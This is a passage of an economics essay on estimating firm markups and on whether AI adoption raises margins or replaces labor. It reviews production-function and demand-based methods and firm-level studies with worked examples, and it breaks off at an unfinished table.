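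In *A Simple Approach to Valuing Intangibles and Rents*, Chiu, Jagannathan and colleagues (2025) capitalize intangibles in much the same way but still interpret most of the remaining market value of listed companies as rent, according to a summary on progress.org. They differ from Crouzet and Eberly less over how to count the assets than over what to call the part of a company's value that the assets don't explain.

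Zero pure profit also does not show that a market is open. Suppose the software company spent an extra 13.3 a year on exclusive contracts that kept its data away from rivals. Its adjusted profit would be zero, but its customers would still pay 100.

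## Whether production data can tell new technology from pricing power

Economists disagree about why margins rose, though both sides mostly use the same kinds of company accounts and census records. One reason they disagree is that the markup formula requires information that those records don't contain.

Dividing an input's output elasticity by its revenue share gives the markup only if the firm can buy as much of the input as it wants at the recorded price. Fernald and colleagues write the relation for firms that cannot:

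$$\theta = \mu \times s \times (1+\tau).$$

The new term $\tau$ is the *wedge*, the proportion by which the cost of one more unit of the input exceeds its recorded price. The wedge on labor is positive if an employer has to raise everyone's pay to attract another worker, or has to train each new hire.

The accounts show only labor's revenue share, $s$, which fell from 0.45 to 0.25 when the example firm adopted AI. Every row of this table after the first is consistent with the lower share.

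| Explanation | Labor's elasticity | Markup | Wedge on labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption (share of 0.45) | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Only pricing power changed | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Only technology changed | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Only the employer's power over wages changed | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| What happened, with the price held at 100 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 0 |

An economist has to fix two of the three unknowns to solve for the third. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who study how economies misallocate resources, assumed that all firms in an industry have the same markup and attributed the remaining differences between firms to wedges. De Loecker and Warzynski in effect assumed equal wedges and attributed the differences to markups. Fernald and colleagues say that both approaches settle the matter "by assumption rather than by data".

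The markup estimated from production data is a residual, whatever is left over once the economist has an elasticity and a revenue share. Robert Solow's 1957 measure of technical progress was also a residual, the part of output growth that growth in inputs did not explain. Later work found that it included the effects of markups, idle capacity and badly measured inputs. Errors in the elasticity, the share or the wedge end up in the markup in the same way.

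Fernald and colleagues also propose a check on how much of the result comes from the assumptions. They calculate how much of the variation in revenue shares the estimated elasticities explain and how much is left to be attributed to markups. With the 2020 code of De Loecker and colleagues and about 190,000 observations on listed companies, elasticities explain 4 percent, and the other 96 percent is attributed to markups. Among firms in the same industry and year, the method attributes all of the variation to markups because it gives those firms the same elasticity. Even the most flexible formula they tried attributed 89 percent to markups. Most narrow industries have too few listed companies for anyone to estimate how their technologies differ, so these figures don't show that technology matters little.

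### Sales in place of output

The formula uses the elasticity of output measured in units, but most datasets record only sales. *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the elasticity of sales is used instead, the resulting estimate is uninformative about the markup.

Before the example firm adopted AI, its output elasticity of materials was 0.30, so 1 percent more materials gave 0.30 percent more output. Its markup was 1.11, which implies that customers bought 10 percent more when the price fell by 1 percent. To sell the extra output, the firm had to cut its price by 0.03 percent, so its revenue rose by only 0.27 percent. Materials were also 0.27 of its revenue, so dividing the revenue elasticity by the materials share gives a markup of 1 rather than the actual 1.11.

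After adoption, the output elasticity of materials is 0.3375 and customers are half as sensitive to price. A firm that uses 1 percent more materials must now cut its price by 0.0675 percent to sell the extra output, so its revenue again rises by 0.27 percent. The true markup has risen from 1.11 to 1.25, but the estimated markup is still 1.

This happens with any numbers. If $\eta$ is the percentage change in sales volume when the price changes by one percent, the *revenue elasticity*, the percentage rise in revenue from one percent more of the input, is

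$$\theta^{R} = \theta\left(1-\frac{1}{|\eta|}\right) = \frac{\theta}{\mu},$$

because a firm that maximizes profit sets its markup at $|\eta|/(|\eta|-1)$. A firm that minimizes cost has a revenue share of $\theta/\mu$ too, so the ratio is always 1. Put another way, a firm keeps buying materials until the last dollar spent on them brings in one dollar of sales, and that is all the revenue data can reveal. Bond and colleagues prove that the result also holds when a few large firms react to each other's decisions.

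Not all published estimates equal 1, which Bond and colleagues attribute to other errors, including costs of adjusting inputs and mistakes in estimating the revenue elasticity. If they are right, a figure such as 1.61 could largely reflect these errors. De Loecker and colleagues tried to control for unobserved prices with firms' market shares, but that requires the kind of assumption about how firms compete that the production approach was supposed to avoid. Adjusting sales for an industry's average price doesn't help either, since a firm with market power can charge a different price from the average.

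A better regression could recover the output elasticity from sales only if some event changed how much material a firm uses without changing its price. Such events are hard to find, because a firm that uses more material makes more and usually has to cut its price to sell the extra output. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) reaches a similar negative conclusion.

*Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) proves that revenue data are enough to tell technology from pricing power under the added assumption of *monopolistic competition*, where each firm faces its own demand curve and ignores how any single rival will respond. *Nonparametric Identification of Production Function, Total Factor Productivity, and Markup* (2020) had already shown that markups could be recovered from revenue under some conditions. Monopolistic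 competition may describe restaurants or clothing brands fairly well, but it is a poor description of the companies that make advanced AI chips, which are few and watch each other closely.

Some economists think revenue data can show trends in markups even if the estimated levels are wrong. Fernald and colleagues report that De Ridder and two co-authors simulated an industry of competing firms and found a correlation of 0.93 between true markups and those estimated from revenue. In French manufacturing data, however, the correlation between markups estimated from revenue and those estimated from quantities was 0.3. The French figure deserves more weight because the simulated firms satisfied the model's assumptions.

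### Inferring productivity from what firms buy

Even with data on quantities, economists would have to separate the effect of buying more inputs from the effect of a productive year. Most use a *control function*, meaning they infer productivity from a firm's observable choices. De Loecker and colleagues used investment, and others use purchases of materials.

Productivity must then be the only unobserved influence on what the firm buys. Market power makes this unlikely, since a firm whose product has become fashionable buys more materials without becoming more productive. Purchases must also rise whenever productivity does, yet a firm that keeps its price and sales volume fixed needs fewer materials when it becomes more productive. Economists also usually assume that a firm's productivity depends only on its productivity a year earlier and an unpredictable change. With revenue data, this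 assumption must hold for productivity and price combined, although the two change for different reasons.

Doraszelski and Li (2025), in *Production Function Estimation without Invertibility*, tested the assumption that productivity can be fully inferred from current purchases. If it could, last year's purchases would not help predict this year's output. They rejected the assumption by a wide margin in data on Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006 and US manufacturing industries from 1958 to 2018.

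The basic repair adds next year's capital stock to the regression that predicts this year's output. A firm chooses that capital knowing things about its productivity that the economist can't see, so including it supplies some of the missing information. This provably removes the bias in some cases and reduces it in others, but it doesn't supply the missing prices.

*Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Production Functions Invariant to Productivity Dynamics* (Utamaru, 2026) drops the assumption about how productivity changes from year to year. The method compares a firm's purchases of raw materials, electricity and water. Productivity affects all three, but the firm buys them in separate markets, so a chance event that affects one purchase should be unrelated to the others. The variation the three share then reveals productivity, and one year of data is enough.

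Utamaru applied this to 502 Japanese manufacturing industries. The median markup was 0.93, compared with 1.03 under the standard method, and 37 percent of industries had a markup above 1, compared with 54 percent. In Utamaru's simulations, the standard method overestimated the elasticity of materials by as much as 63 percent when an event changed the path of firms' productivity, as adopting AI could well do. But a median of 0.93 would mean that the typical industry sells below marginal cost, which is hard to believe, so the new estimates probably contain some other error.

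The method would also be awkward to use on AI suppliers. Utamaru considers a shock that affects electricity and water together the most important threat to it, and data centers run on electricity and often use water for cooling. A more basic limitation is that both repairs, as applied by Doraszelski and Li and by Utamaru, assume each firm has a single productivity level that raises the output of all its inputs alike, so neither can detect software taking over the work of employees.

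### Two inputs, two answers

A firm has only one price and one marginal cost, so any input that it can adjust freely should give the same markup. Raval (2022), in *Testing the Production Approach to Markup Estimation*, checked this with manufacturing data from several countries and with records from the stores of a large US retailer. Fernald and colleagues give the approximate changes in average manufacturing markups:

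| Country and period | Estimated from labor | Estimated from materials |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1970–2010 | +90% | −50% |
| Chile, 1978–1996 | −20% | +15% |
| Colombia, 1978–1996 | −30% | +10% |
| India, 1998–2014 | −40% | no change |
| Indonesia, 1991–2000 | −10% | +5% |

Estimating markups from labor implies that American manufacturers gained enormous pricing power, while estimating them from materials implies that they lost it. In every dataset, firms with high markups by one measure tended to have low markups by the other. The gaps are much too large to be due to chance. Raval found similar patterns in data on quantities, so using sales in place of output isn't the only cause.

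Either firms can't adjust at least one of these inputs freely, or the elasticities are wrong. The American markups closely resemble those of the example firm after it adopted AI, when an analyst using old elasticities estimated a labor markup that was far too high and a materials markup that was too low. Growing power over wages would, by itself, raise only the labor markup. So the fall in the materials markup suggests that the elasticities missed a change in technology, unless American manufacturers really lost pricing power on that scale.

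The other four countries don't fit a simple story of automation, since their labor figures fell. Materials aren't a safe choice of input either, because the markup in Colombia fell by 70 percent when Raval used energy and rose by 20 percent when he used other raw materials.

Costs of hiring and firing may explain some of the disagreement. Russell Cooper, John Haltiwanger and Jonathan Willis find that these costs are large and growing in US manufacturing. According to Fernald and colleagues, those estimates imply that ignoring the costs makes markups appear to differ more and more across firms, even if true markups are the same.

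### How finer industries remove the trend

If changing technology explains the estimated rise in markups, that rise should shrink when output elasticities are allowed to differ more between firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2022), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, tested this with US census data on factories.

Suppose two narrow industries in the same broad group both have a markup of 1.25, but the output elasticity of materials is 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other, so materials account for 0.40 and 0.56 of revenue. An economist who estimates a single elasticity of 0.6 for the whole group gets markups of 1.50 and 1.07, which average 1.29 if the industries are the same size. If the industry with the lower materials share then grows to three-quarters of the group's sales and the estimated elasticity stays at 0.6, the average rises to 1.39 even though no firm has changed its markup.

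The table gives average markups for 1977 and 2012 from Foster and colleagues, with approximate values from Fernald and colleagues. All the estimates use materials as the flexible input. A translog regression, unlike a Cobb-Douglas one, lets a firm's elasticity depend on its mix of inputs.

| Source of the elasticity | Broad industries | Narrow industries |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas regression | 1.35 to 1.48 | 1.25 to 1.25 |
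| Translog regression | 1.30 to 1.60 | 1.00 to 0.99 |
| Shares of total cost | 1.40 to 1.80 | 1.25 to 1.50 |

The rise disappears in regressions for narrow industries. Foster and colleagues also find that the differences between the broad and detailed estimates are related to observable changes in technology, such as computer investment per worker. This is some of the best evidence that economists have mistaken technology for pricing power, at least in manufacturing.

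The last row is a problem for that conclusion. Under constant returns, a markup estimated from cost shares is close to revenue divided by total cost, so a rise from 1.25 to 1.50 would mean that recorded costs fell from 80 to 67 cents per dollar of sales. Part of this drop might be profit, and part could be costs that the census misses, because it often leaves out the business services that factories buy. In 1977, labor's share of manufacturing value added was 31 percent in the census records and 58 percent in the national accounts, which combine more sources. If factories have been buying more outside services, recorded costs would fall relative to sales for that reason alone.

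### Markups or markdowns

De Loecker and colleagues estimated markups from the cost of goods sold, which includes production wages. If employers gained power to hold wages down, the gain would appear as a higher price markup with this method. Ren and Zhang (2025) tried to separate the two in *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?* by matching listed companies' accounts to Census Bureau payroll records, which produced about 69,500 yearly observations from 1977 to 2019.

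1. They subtract the wage bill and some fixed costs, such as rent, from total operating costs and call the remainder materials.
2. They estimate output elasticities for labor, materials, physical capital and intangible capital, with one translog formula for each broad industry.
3. The elasticity of materials divided by its revenue share gives the price markup, on the assumption that firms can adjust materials freely and take their price as given.
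4. The same ratio for labor, divided by the markup, gives the wage markdown: what a worker adds to revenue divided by the wage.

Ren and Zhang find that the average price markup stayed about flat while the average wage markdown nearly doubled. Larger firms had higher wage markdowns but lower price markups, contrary to the usual view that size brings power over customers. About 30 percent of the rise in markdowns came from widening differences in productivity between firms. They conclude that employers' power over wages explains most of what others had measured as power over prices.

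This conclusion depends heavily on labor's elasticity. Labor's share of sales fell from 0.21 to 0.10, while its estimated elasticity fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, or about 15 percent, and was down 23 percent at its lowest point. Because the elasticity fell much less than the share, the method assigns most of the gap to markdowns. If the elasticity had fallen in the same proportion as the share, the markdown would not have risen.

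Automation can lower labor's output elasticity as steeply as labor's share, so Ren and Zhang's argument that the share fell steeply enough that their result should survive mistakes in the production function isn't convincing. They acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for technical change that favors one input over another. It also uses the same production function for a broad industry over 43 years, and Foster and colleagues got their largest rises in markups from estimates that used one function for each broad industry.

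Offshoring could also look like a growing wage markdown, because the payroll records cover only workers in the United States. About 40 percent of listed companies' sales come from foreign operations, according to Fernald and colleagues. When a company moves work abroad, its US payroll shrinks relative to its total sales, and subtracting only the US payroll leaves the foreign wages counted as materials.

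The split can be badly wrong, as the example firm shows. If its AI subscription is counted as a material, materials rise from 27 to 37. If its estimated elasticities also don't change when it adopts AI, the materials ratio is 0.30/0.37, or 0.81, and the labor ratio is 0.50/0.25, or 2. Dividing the labor ratio by the materials ratio gives a markdown of 2.47. The firm pays the market wage and its markup has risen to 1.25, but an analyst would conclude that it sells below marginal cost and pays its workers 40 percent of what they add to revenue. A translog formula would correct some of this error, because the firm's mix of inputs has changed, but only to the extent that other firms with a similar mix use similar technology.

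### What a three-way split would need

Labor's share of revenue can fall because firms replace workers with technology, raise prices relative to cost, or lower wages relative to the revenue workers add. Separating these causes takes three measurements, but company accounts supply only one or two revenue shares, so researchers fill the gap with assumptions.

| Research | Main assumption | Where a fall in labor's revenue share mostly goes |
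|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues | One elasticity per sector, no wage markdown | Price markup |
| Demirer | No wage markdown | Labor's elasticity, with the remainder in the markup |
| Ren and Zhang | No technical change that favors one input | Wage markdown |

Adding more inputs doesn't solve this, because each new input brings its own elasticity and perhaps its own wedge. Economists therefore can't divide the 20-point fall in the example firm's labor share among the three causes using only its accounts, since several different splits would fit the data.

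### Estimating markups from customers

Economists who study single industries often estimate markups without production data. They use the prices and sales of many competing products to estimate how many buyers a seller would lose by charging more, then combine that estimate with an assumption about how sellers compete to calculate the markup. Automation can't distort the result directly, because the calculation doesn't need the elasticity of labor or materials.

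For cars, this approach gives different results from the production approach. *The Evolution of Market Power in the US Automobile Industry* (Grieco, Murry and Yurukoglu, 2024) estimates that markups fell substantially between 1980 and 2018, while the production estimates of De Loecker and colleagues differ in both level and trend. Fernald and colleagues attribute much of the gap to improvements in the quality and variety of cars that production methods may not fully capture.

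*Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 categories of consumer products and finds that markups rose between 2006 and 2019. It agrees with De Loecker and colleagues on the direction of the change but not on its size. Nathan Miller, a coauthor, also helped write the critique of the 2020 study's sample, so it is consistent to doubt the 1.61 estimate and still accept that markups rose. For US beer, De Loecker and Paul Scott found similar average markups with both methods, at least in some years and specifications.

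The demand approach has a weakness too, because it relies on an assumption about how sellers compete. If they quietly avoid undercutting each other, their true markups are higher than the calculation suggests. Researchers can sometimes check the assumption against a known event. When the brewers Miller and Coors combined their US operations, demand-based estimates correctly picked up the resulting price increases.

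A reliable estimate of the markup from buyers' behavior would remove one unknown from the equation. If that estimate were 1.25 for the example firm, labor's elasticity divided by one plus its wedge would be 1.25 × 0.25, or 0.3125. Pricing power alone could then not explain labor's lower share, but new technology and lower pay relative to what workers add would both remain possible explanations.

### Why AI makes the problem harder

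Most estimates pool several years of data and many firms. That is reasonable when technology changes slowly and evenly, but AI adoption can be fast and uneven. Suppose half the firms in a sector work as the example firm did before adoption, with a combined elasticity of labor and materials of 0.80, and half work as it does now, with an elasticity of 0.65. All of them charge 100, and the pooled elasticity estimate is 0.725. Non-adopters then appear to have a markup of 1.01 instead of 1.11, and adopters 1.39 instead of 1.25. The estimated gap between the groups is 0.39, while the true gap is 0.14, so comparing them would greatly overstate how much pricing power is associated with AI.

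Separate estimates for adopters would help if economists could identify the adopters, but companies can record AI spending in many places. A subscription may go under cost of goods sold or overhead, the firm's own servers under capital, and the pay of engineers who adapt a model under research and development. Fernald and colleagues ask, more generally, whether a software engineer at a technology firm is production labor or overhead. In the earlier example, moving one AI bill from one line to another raised the firm's estimated markup from 1.11 to 1.37.

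Leaving AI spending out of costs also gives the wrong markup. After adoption, the firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, of which AI is 10. A dataset that misses the AI spending shows costs of 70, so under constant returns the markup appears to be 100/70, or 1.43, instead of 1.25. The error grows as AI becomes a larger share of costs, so it would appear as a rising trend in markups.

Firms also use AI to win customers, for instance to write advertisements or design products. Bond and colleagues show that the markup formula then gives the wrong result even with the correct output elasticity. If a firm always uses a third of an input for marketing, and its accounts don't separate that third, the formula estimates a true markup of 1.25 as 0.83. If a firm shifted its AI use from production to marketing, its estimated markup would fall, even though the marketing might be increasing its pricing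 power.

Quality is even harder to measure. If a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its price by 20 percent, its sales data can't show whether customers are getting a better product or paying more for the same one. Sales are a misleading measure of efficiency even for simple goods. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied 11 manufactured products, including coffee and ready-mixed concrete, for which they had both prices and quantities. Factories that produced more physical output from the same inputs tended to charge less, while those that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge more. This comparison is harder for an AI service that drafts contracts, because its output has no unit as obvious as a cubic yard of concrete.

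### Data that would settle the question

The most useful additional data would be prices and quantities for each firm's products, with some measure of quality. Economists would also need AI spending reported separately, however firms' accounts classify it, including the price and quantity of services bought, and payroll records showing the type and hours of work. They could then estimate elasticities separately for AI adopters and check whether labor, materials and AI all gave the same markup.

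Some recent studies use chance events to avoid estimating a production function. Fernald and colleagues describe one that used nearly random variation in public construction contracts in Ecuador to estimate how much extra output firms got from extra inputs, and another based on randomized grants to very small businesses in Sri Lanka.

A similar study of AI adopters might give some firms extra orders at random and record what it cost to fill them. Once the example firm had time to adjust all its inputs, filling an extra $1 million of orders at its usual price would cost $800,000, which gives the markup of 1.25 without estimating an elasticity. Varying the wage in job advertisements would show how many more people apply when pay rises, and therefore how large a wage markdown the firm could impose. If there were no markdown, the equation would give a labor elasticity of 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.3125,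 down from 0.50.

Economists could then say how much new technology, prices and wages each contributed to the fall in labor's share. To attribute the technology part to AI rather than to contractors, they would also need records of who did which work before and after adoption.

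## What happens to margins and labor when firms adopt AI

Few datasets record who did which work before and after a firm adopted AI, so economists have followed adopters over time and compared them with similar firms to see whether adoption lowers labor costs, raises markups, or does both or neither. The example firm would have both lower labor costs and a higher markup if it held its price at 100, but only lower labor costs if it cut its price to keep its old markup.

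### Markups and margins among adopters

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* found no significant rise in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI, such as sales-forecasting software. However, markup estimates are noisy and could hide a modest rise. The OECD's evidence on generative AI is only descriptive. It suggests openings for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities.

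The faster markup growth that the OECD linked to AI patenting may reflect growing market power, since patents stop rivals from copying. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and large incumbents often bought AI start-ups. But AI developers spend heavily on research, which many markup estimates leave out of marginal cost, and for some of them, rising markups may have come first and paid for the research.

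*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) examines profit margins at companies that adopt AI. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search 340,361 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for statements that a company was using or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter once such statements appeared in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector that had similar size, growth and margins, and followed them for up to three years after adoption.

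The table shows the average difference between adopters and their matches, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The EBITDA margin is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, as a share of revenue.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly employment growth | −0.3 (0.4) | −0.7 (0.3) |
| Yearly revenue growth | −1.8 (0.7) | +0.7 (0.8) |
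| Yearly growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 (0.6) | +1.6 (0.9) |
| EBITDA margin | −0.4 (1.3) | +2.2 (1.2) |

In the later results, hiring slows and margins rise, which looks like labor substitution. The margin result is weak, though. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.5 points, and adopters' margins were already diverging from those of matched firms before adoption. Over the whole period, the estimated rise was only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

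The effect of slower hiring also seems too small to explain a 2.2-point rise in margin. Suppose wages are 25 percent of revenue and pay per worker does not change. If revenue per employee grows 1.6 points faster each year, wages as a share of revenue fall by about 0.4 points a year, or 1.2 points after three years. Higher prices, lower spending on other inputs or chance would have to account for the rest. A company can also raise its EBITDA margin, like its operating margin, by buying its AI systems instead of renting them.

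### Where AI replaces tasks but the firm grows

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured which tasks AI took over at US listed companies from 2014 to 2023. They searched 58 million online résumés for employees who built AI applications and extracted more than a million uses, such as forecasting loan fraud. They then compared the wording of each use with descriptions of about 20,000 work tasks from a Labor Department database. They counted a task as exposed to a use if the pair ranked in the top 5 percent of all pairs for similarity.

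When a task's exposure to AI at a company rose by one standard deviation, demand for the related skills in the company's job advertisements fell by 2 percent relative to other tasks.

The effect on jobs depended on how much of the job AI could do. If AI files an accountant's expense reports, the accountant can spend the time on other work, but a chatbot may take over most of a customer-service agent's job. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of company employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. A one-standard-deviation rise in how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 percent.

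Within companies, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed ones. But companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the lost work. When Hampole and colleagues included this growth, the highly exposed occupations' share of total employment rose slightly.

Researchers used recruiting patterns to check that adopters weren't simply better companies. A company that had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates could adopt AI more cheaply. Adoption predicted by these hiring ties led to faster growth in revenue, productivity, profits and employment. The estimates could still be too high if those universities also produced better programmers in general, who could help a company grow without AI.

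In a simple comparison, companies with one standard deviation more AI use had about 31 percent higher sales and 42 percent higher profits, measured as sales minus cost of goods sold. That implies a gross margin of about 43 percent for a company that would otherwise have 40 percent. But companies often record the pay of AI engineers as overhead or research, so this measure of profit may leave out much of the cost of AI. The comparison also doesn't adjust for better companies being more likely to adopt AI.

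### Wages that rise with productivity

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used survey and accounting data on more than 12,000 nonfinancial firms in the European Union and the United States from 2019 to 2024. European adopters had 16 percent more revenue per employee than non-adopters of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. Controlling for investment, profitability, debt and total assets reduced the gap to 2.8 percent.

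Better firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so Aldasoro and colleagues then replaced each European firm's answer about AI use with the answers of similar US firms. With the same controls, they estimated that adoption raised revenue per employee by 4.1 percent, with a standard error of 1.9, and had no significant effect on employment.

Most of the gain seems to have gone to workers. Average pay rose by 3.3 percent and value added per employee by 3.4 percent, so labor's share of value added hardly changed. A wage bill equal to 25 percent of revenue would fall to about 24.8 percent. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a somewhat larger shift toward profit, but they provide no evidence that the average European adopter earned much by replacing labor.

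But the US comparison may not remove the selection problem. The researchers matched firms on sector, size, investment per worker, issues of bonds or shares, innovation and formal performance monitoring. If two European firms of the same size in the same sector get different predicted AI use, the difference therefore comes only from the other characteristics or from chance. Innovation and good monitoring can raise productivity without AI, and the final regression does not control for either. Without the financial controls, the US-based measure gives a gap of 15.6 percent, almost the same as the gap based on the firms' own answers.

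*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) also finds that part of AI adopters' productivity advantage comes from their skills and digital technology.

Revenue per employee is also an ambiguous measure of productivity because it depends on price. If the example firm cuts its workforce in proportion to its wage bill, from 45 to 25, and keeps its price at 100, revenue per worker rises by 80 percent. If it also cuts the price to 88.9, revenue per worker rises by only 60 percent, although output per worker is the same in both cases. A firm that uses market power to keep its saving therefore appears more productive than one that passes it on to customers.

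### What executives report

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed finance executives, who said on average that AI raised their firms' labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0 percent in 2026. But the 2025 gain was smaller when calculated from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI: about 0.8 percent in high-skill services and finance, and about 0.4 percent in other sectors. The researchers think revenue may lag behind the real improvement and miss some gains in quality.

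Little of the calculated gain came from using more capital per worker. Aldasoro and colleagues had attributed the European gain mainly to extra capital, although their regression already held the previous year's assets constant. Baslandze and colleagues say that the part capital doesn't explain could reflect greater efficiency, better products, changes in purchased inputs or higher markups, so some of what executives describe as productivity could be pricing power.

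The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Large companies planned cuts, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, who also reported small past changes in employment and productivity and expected moderate changes ahead. Executives know their own plans, but they have to guess how many people they would have employed without AI.

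### What firms pay freelancers and AI vendors

Ramp processes card payments and bills for businesses, so it has records of what they spend on AI and freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study by a Ramp researcher, uses these records for thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025. The firms' spending on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent of their total spending, while their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

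Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had relied on them little. The most reliant firms cut the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces by 15 percentage points more, and raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that for each dollar these firms cut from freelance spending, they spent 3 cents more on AI, while the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

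The 3 cents of AI spending per dollar cut from freelancing shows how much firms saved only if AI replaced all the lost freelance work. Suppose a firm spends $100 less on freelancers, $90 because a project ended and $10 because AI now does the work for $3. The data would show 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar cut, but AI would have saved 70 percent of the cost of the work it took over, not 97 percent. Firms that relied heavily on freelancers in one quarter are also likely to cut back later for reasons unrelated to AI. Stevens acknowledges that these firms' freelance spending already differed before ChatGPT, and that the data omit some in-house costs, such as engineers who maintain the AI.

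Even if AI had replaced all the freelancers for free, the firms would have saved less than 1 percent of their recorded spending. The study shows that substitution probably happens, but this kind of work costs too little to explain high margins.

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to employment data for 21,559 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. The top third of adopters by AI spending per employee increased their headcount by about 10 percent over the next two years, relative to similar firms that adopted later. The other adopters' headcount did not change significantly.

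AI is unlikely to have caused all of that growth. The heaviest adopters averaged only 27 employees and spent about $34 per employee a month, or about $900 for the whole firm. Their headcount was already growing faster than that of other firms, and it differed from the comparison group's in some months before adoption. Venture capitalists had backed 34 percent of all adopters and 10 percent of firms that never adopted. Young companies that have just raised money tend to hire people and buy software at the same time.

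Growth in headcount does not rule out substitution either. If the example firm cut its price to 88.9 and doubled its sales, its wage bill would rise from 45 to 50, even though AI had replaced 20 of the original 45 in wages per unit. Some of the added sales would come from competitors, which might then cut jobs, so job growth at adopters may not mean more jobs overall.

### A rising labor share in China

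Zhu, Chen and Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, find that Chinese listed companies that mentioned AI more paid a larger share of their revenue to employees, contrary to the labor-substitution account. They used 34,105 yearly observations from 2008 to 2022 and measured AI use by counting how often 221 AI terms appeared in the part of each annual report where managers discuss the business. They attribute the larger share to hiring more high-skilled workers, with little loss of low-skilled jobs.

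The reported size of the effect is hard to accept. Zhu and colleagues say that a 10-percentage-point rise in AI intensity raises labor's share of revenue by 2.3 points, but they measure intensity as the logarithm of a word count, which can't be expressed in percentage points. If they mean a 10 percent increase in mentions, doubling the mentions would raise labor's share by about 16 points, more than the sample average share of 13.2 percent.

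Their regression also controls for each company's net profit margin, so it compares companies with the same margin and cannot show whether AI shifts revenue from wages to profits. If labor's share rises while the margin stays the same, some other cost must fall as a share of revenue. For example, a company might hire software engineers to do work it used to buy from contractors. The result is evidence that AI need not lower labor's share, but it does little to explain where high profits come from.

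### Software that raises prices

AI can raise margins without replacing workers if it helps a firm set prices. Suppose the example firm, before it automates any work, pays 1 for software that identifies customers willing to pay more. It raises its average price from 100 to 104 and loses no sales. Profit rises from 10 to 13, and wages fall from 45 to 43 percent of revenue, so the accounts look like those of a firm that has replaced a small amount of labor, although no one has lost a job.

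In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Jonathan Adams, Min Fang, Zheng Liu and Yajie Wang identified firms that advertised pricing jobs requiring AI skills. These firms' sales, employment and markups grew faster than other firms'. But larger and more productive firms were more likely to advertise such jobs, so AI pricing may not have caused the difference.

Evidence from German gas stations is more informative because prices are public and the product is nearly identical everywhere. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Margins rose at adopting stations that had local competitors, but not at those without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at stations without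 competitors too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition and that the higher margins in this case came from market power.

### How the measure of AI changes the answer

Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that studies can reach different conclusions because their data capture different things. The data may cover the invention or the use of AI, tools built in-house or bought from suppliers, and firms' actions or investors' beliefs. The OECD's different results for AI patenting and AI use are an example.

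| Research | What counts as AI adoption | What happened to employment |
|---|---|---|
| Hampole and colleagues | Employees' résumés describe building AI | Grew faster at adopters |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | The firm reports using AI or big data analytics | No significant change |
| Rice and Guerrini | Two consecutive earnings calls describe AI use | Grew more slowly after late 2022 |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Regular payments to AI vendors | Rose at the heaviest spenders only |

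The résumé measure misses firms that only buy AI from others, while payment records can miss employees who use free tools. On earnings calls, executives choose what to tell investors, and they may cite AI to explain layoffs that would have happened anyway. When Rice and Guerrini counted only statements that the language model had classified with a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, the estimated slowdown in employment growth rose from 1.4 to 2.7 points.

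Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2025) measured how exposed the workforces of US listed companies were to generative AI. According to Hampole and colleagues, Eisfeldt and Schubert's team argues that adoption raised profitability by reducing labor costs. This is the most direct support for labor substitution as a source of profit, but exposure measures what AI could do in a firm's jobs, not whether the firm uses it. Kharazian and colleagues point out that two firms with the same kinds of workers can differ sharply in how much AI they use.

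### What a decisive study would observe

Most of these studies have data on revenue but not price, so they can't distinguish selling more from charging more. AI intensity is associated with lower prices in industry data, but those data don't show what individual adopters charged. A better study would record each firm's prices, quantities, payroll and AI spending for several years before and after adoption. The table shows how these data would distinguish three cases for the example firm, which before adoption charged 100 per unit, of which 45 went to wages and 10 was profit.

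| What the firm does | Price | Quantity | Wages per unit | AI cost per unit | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
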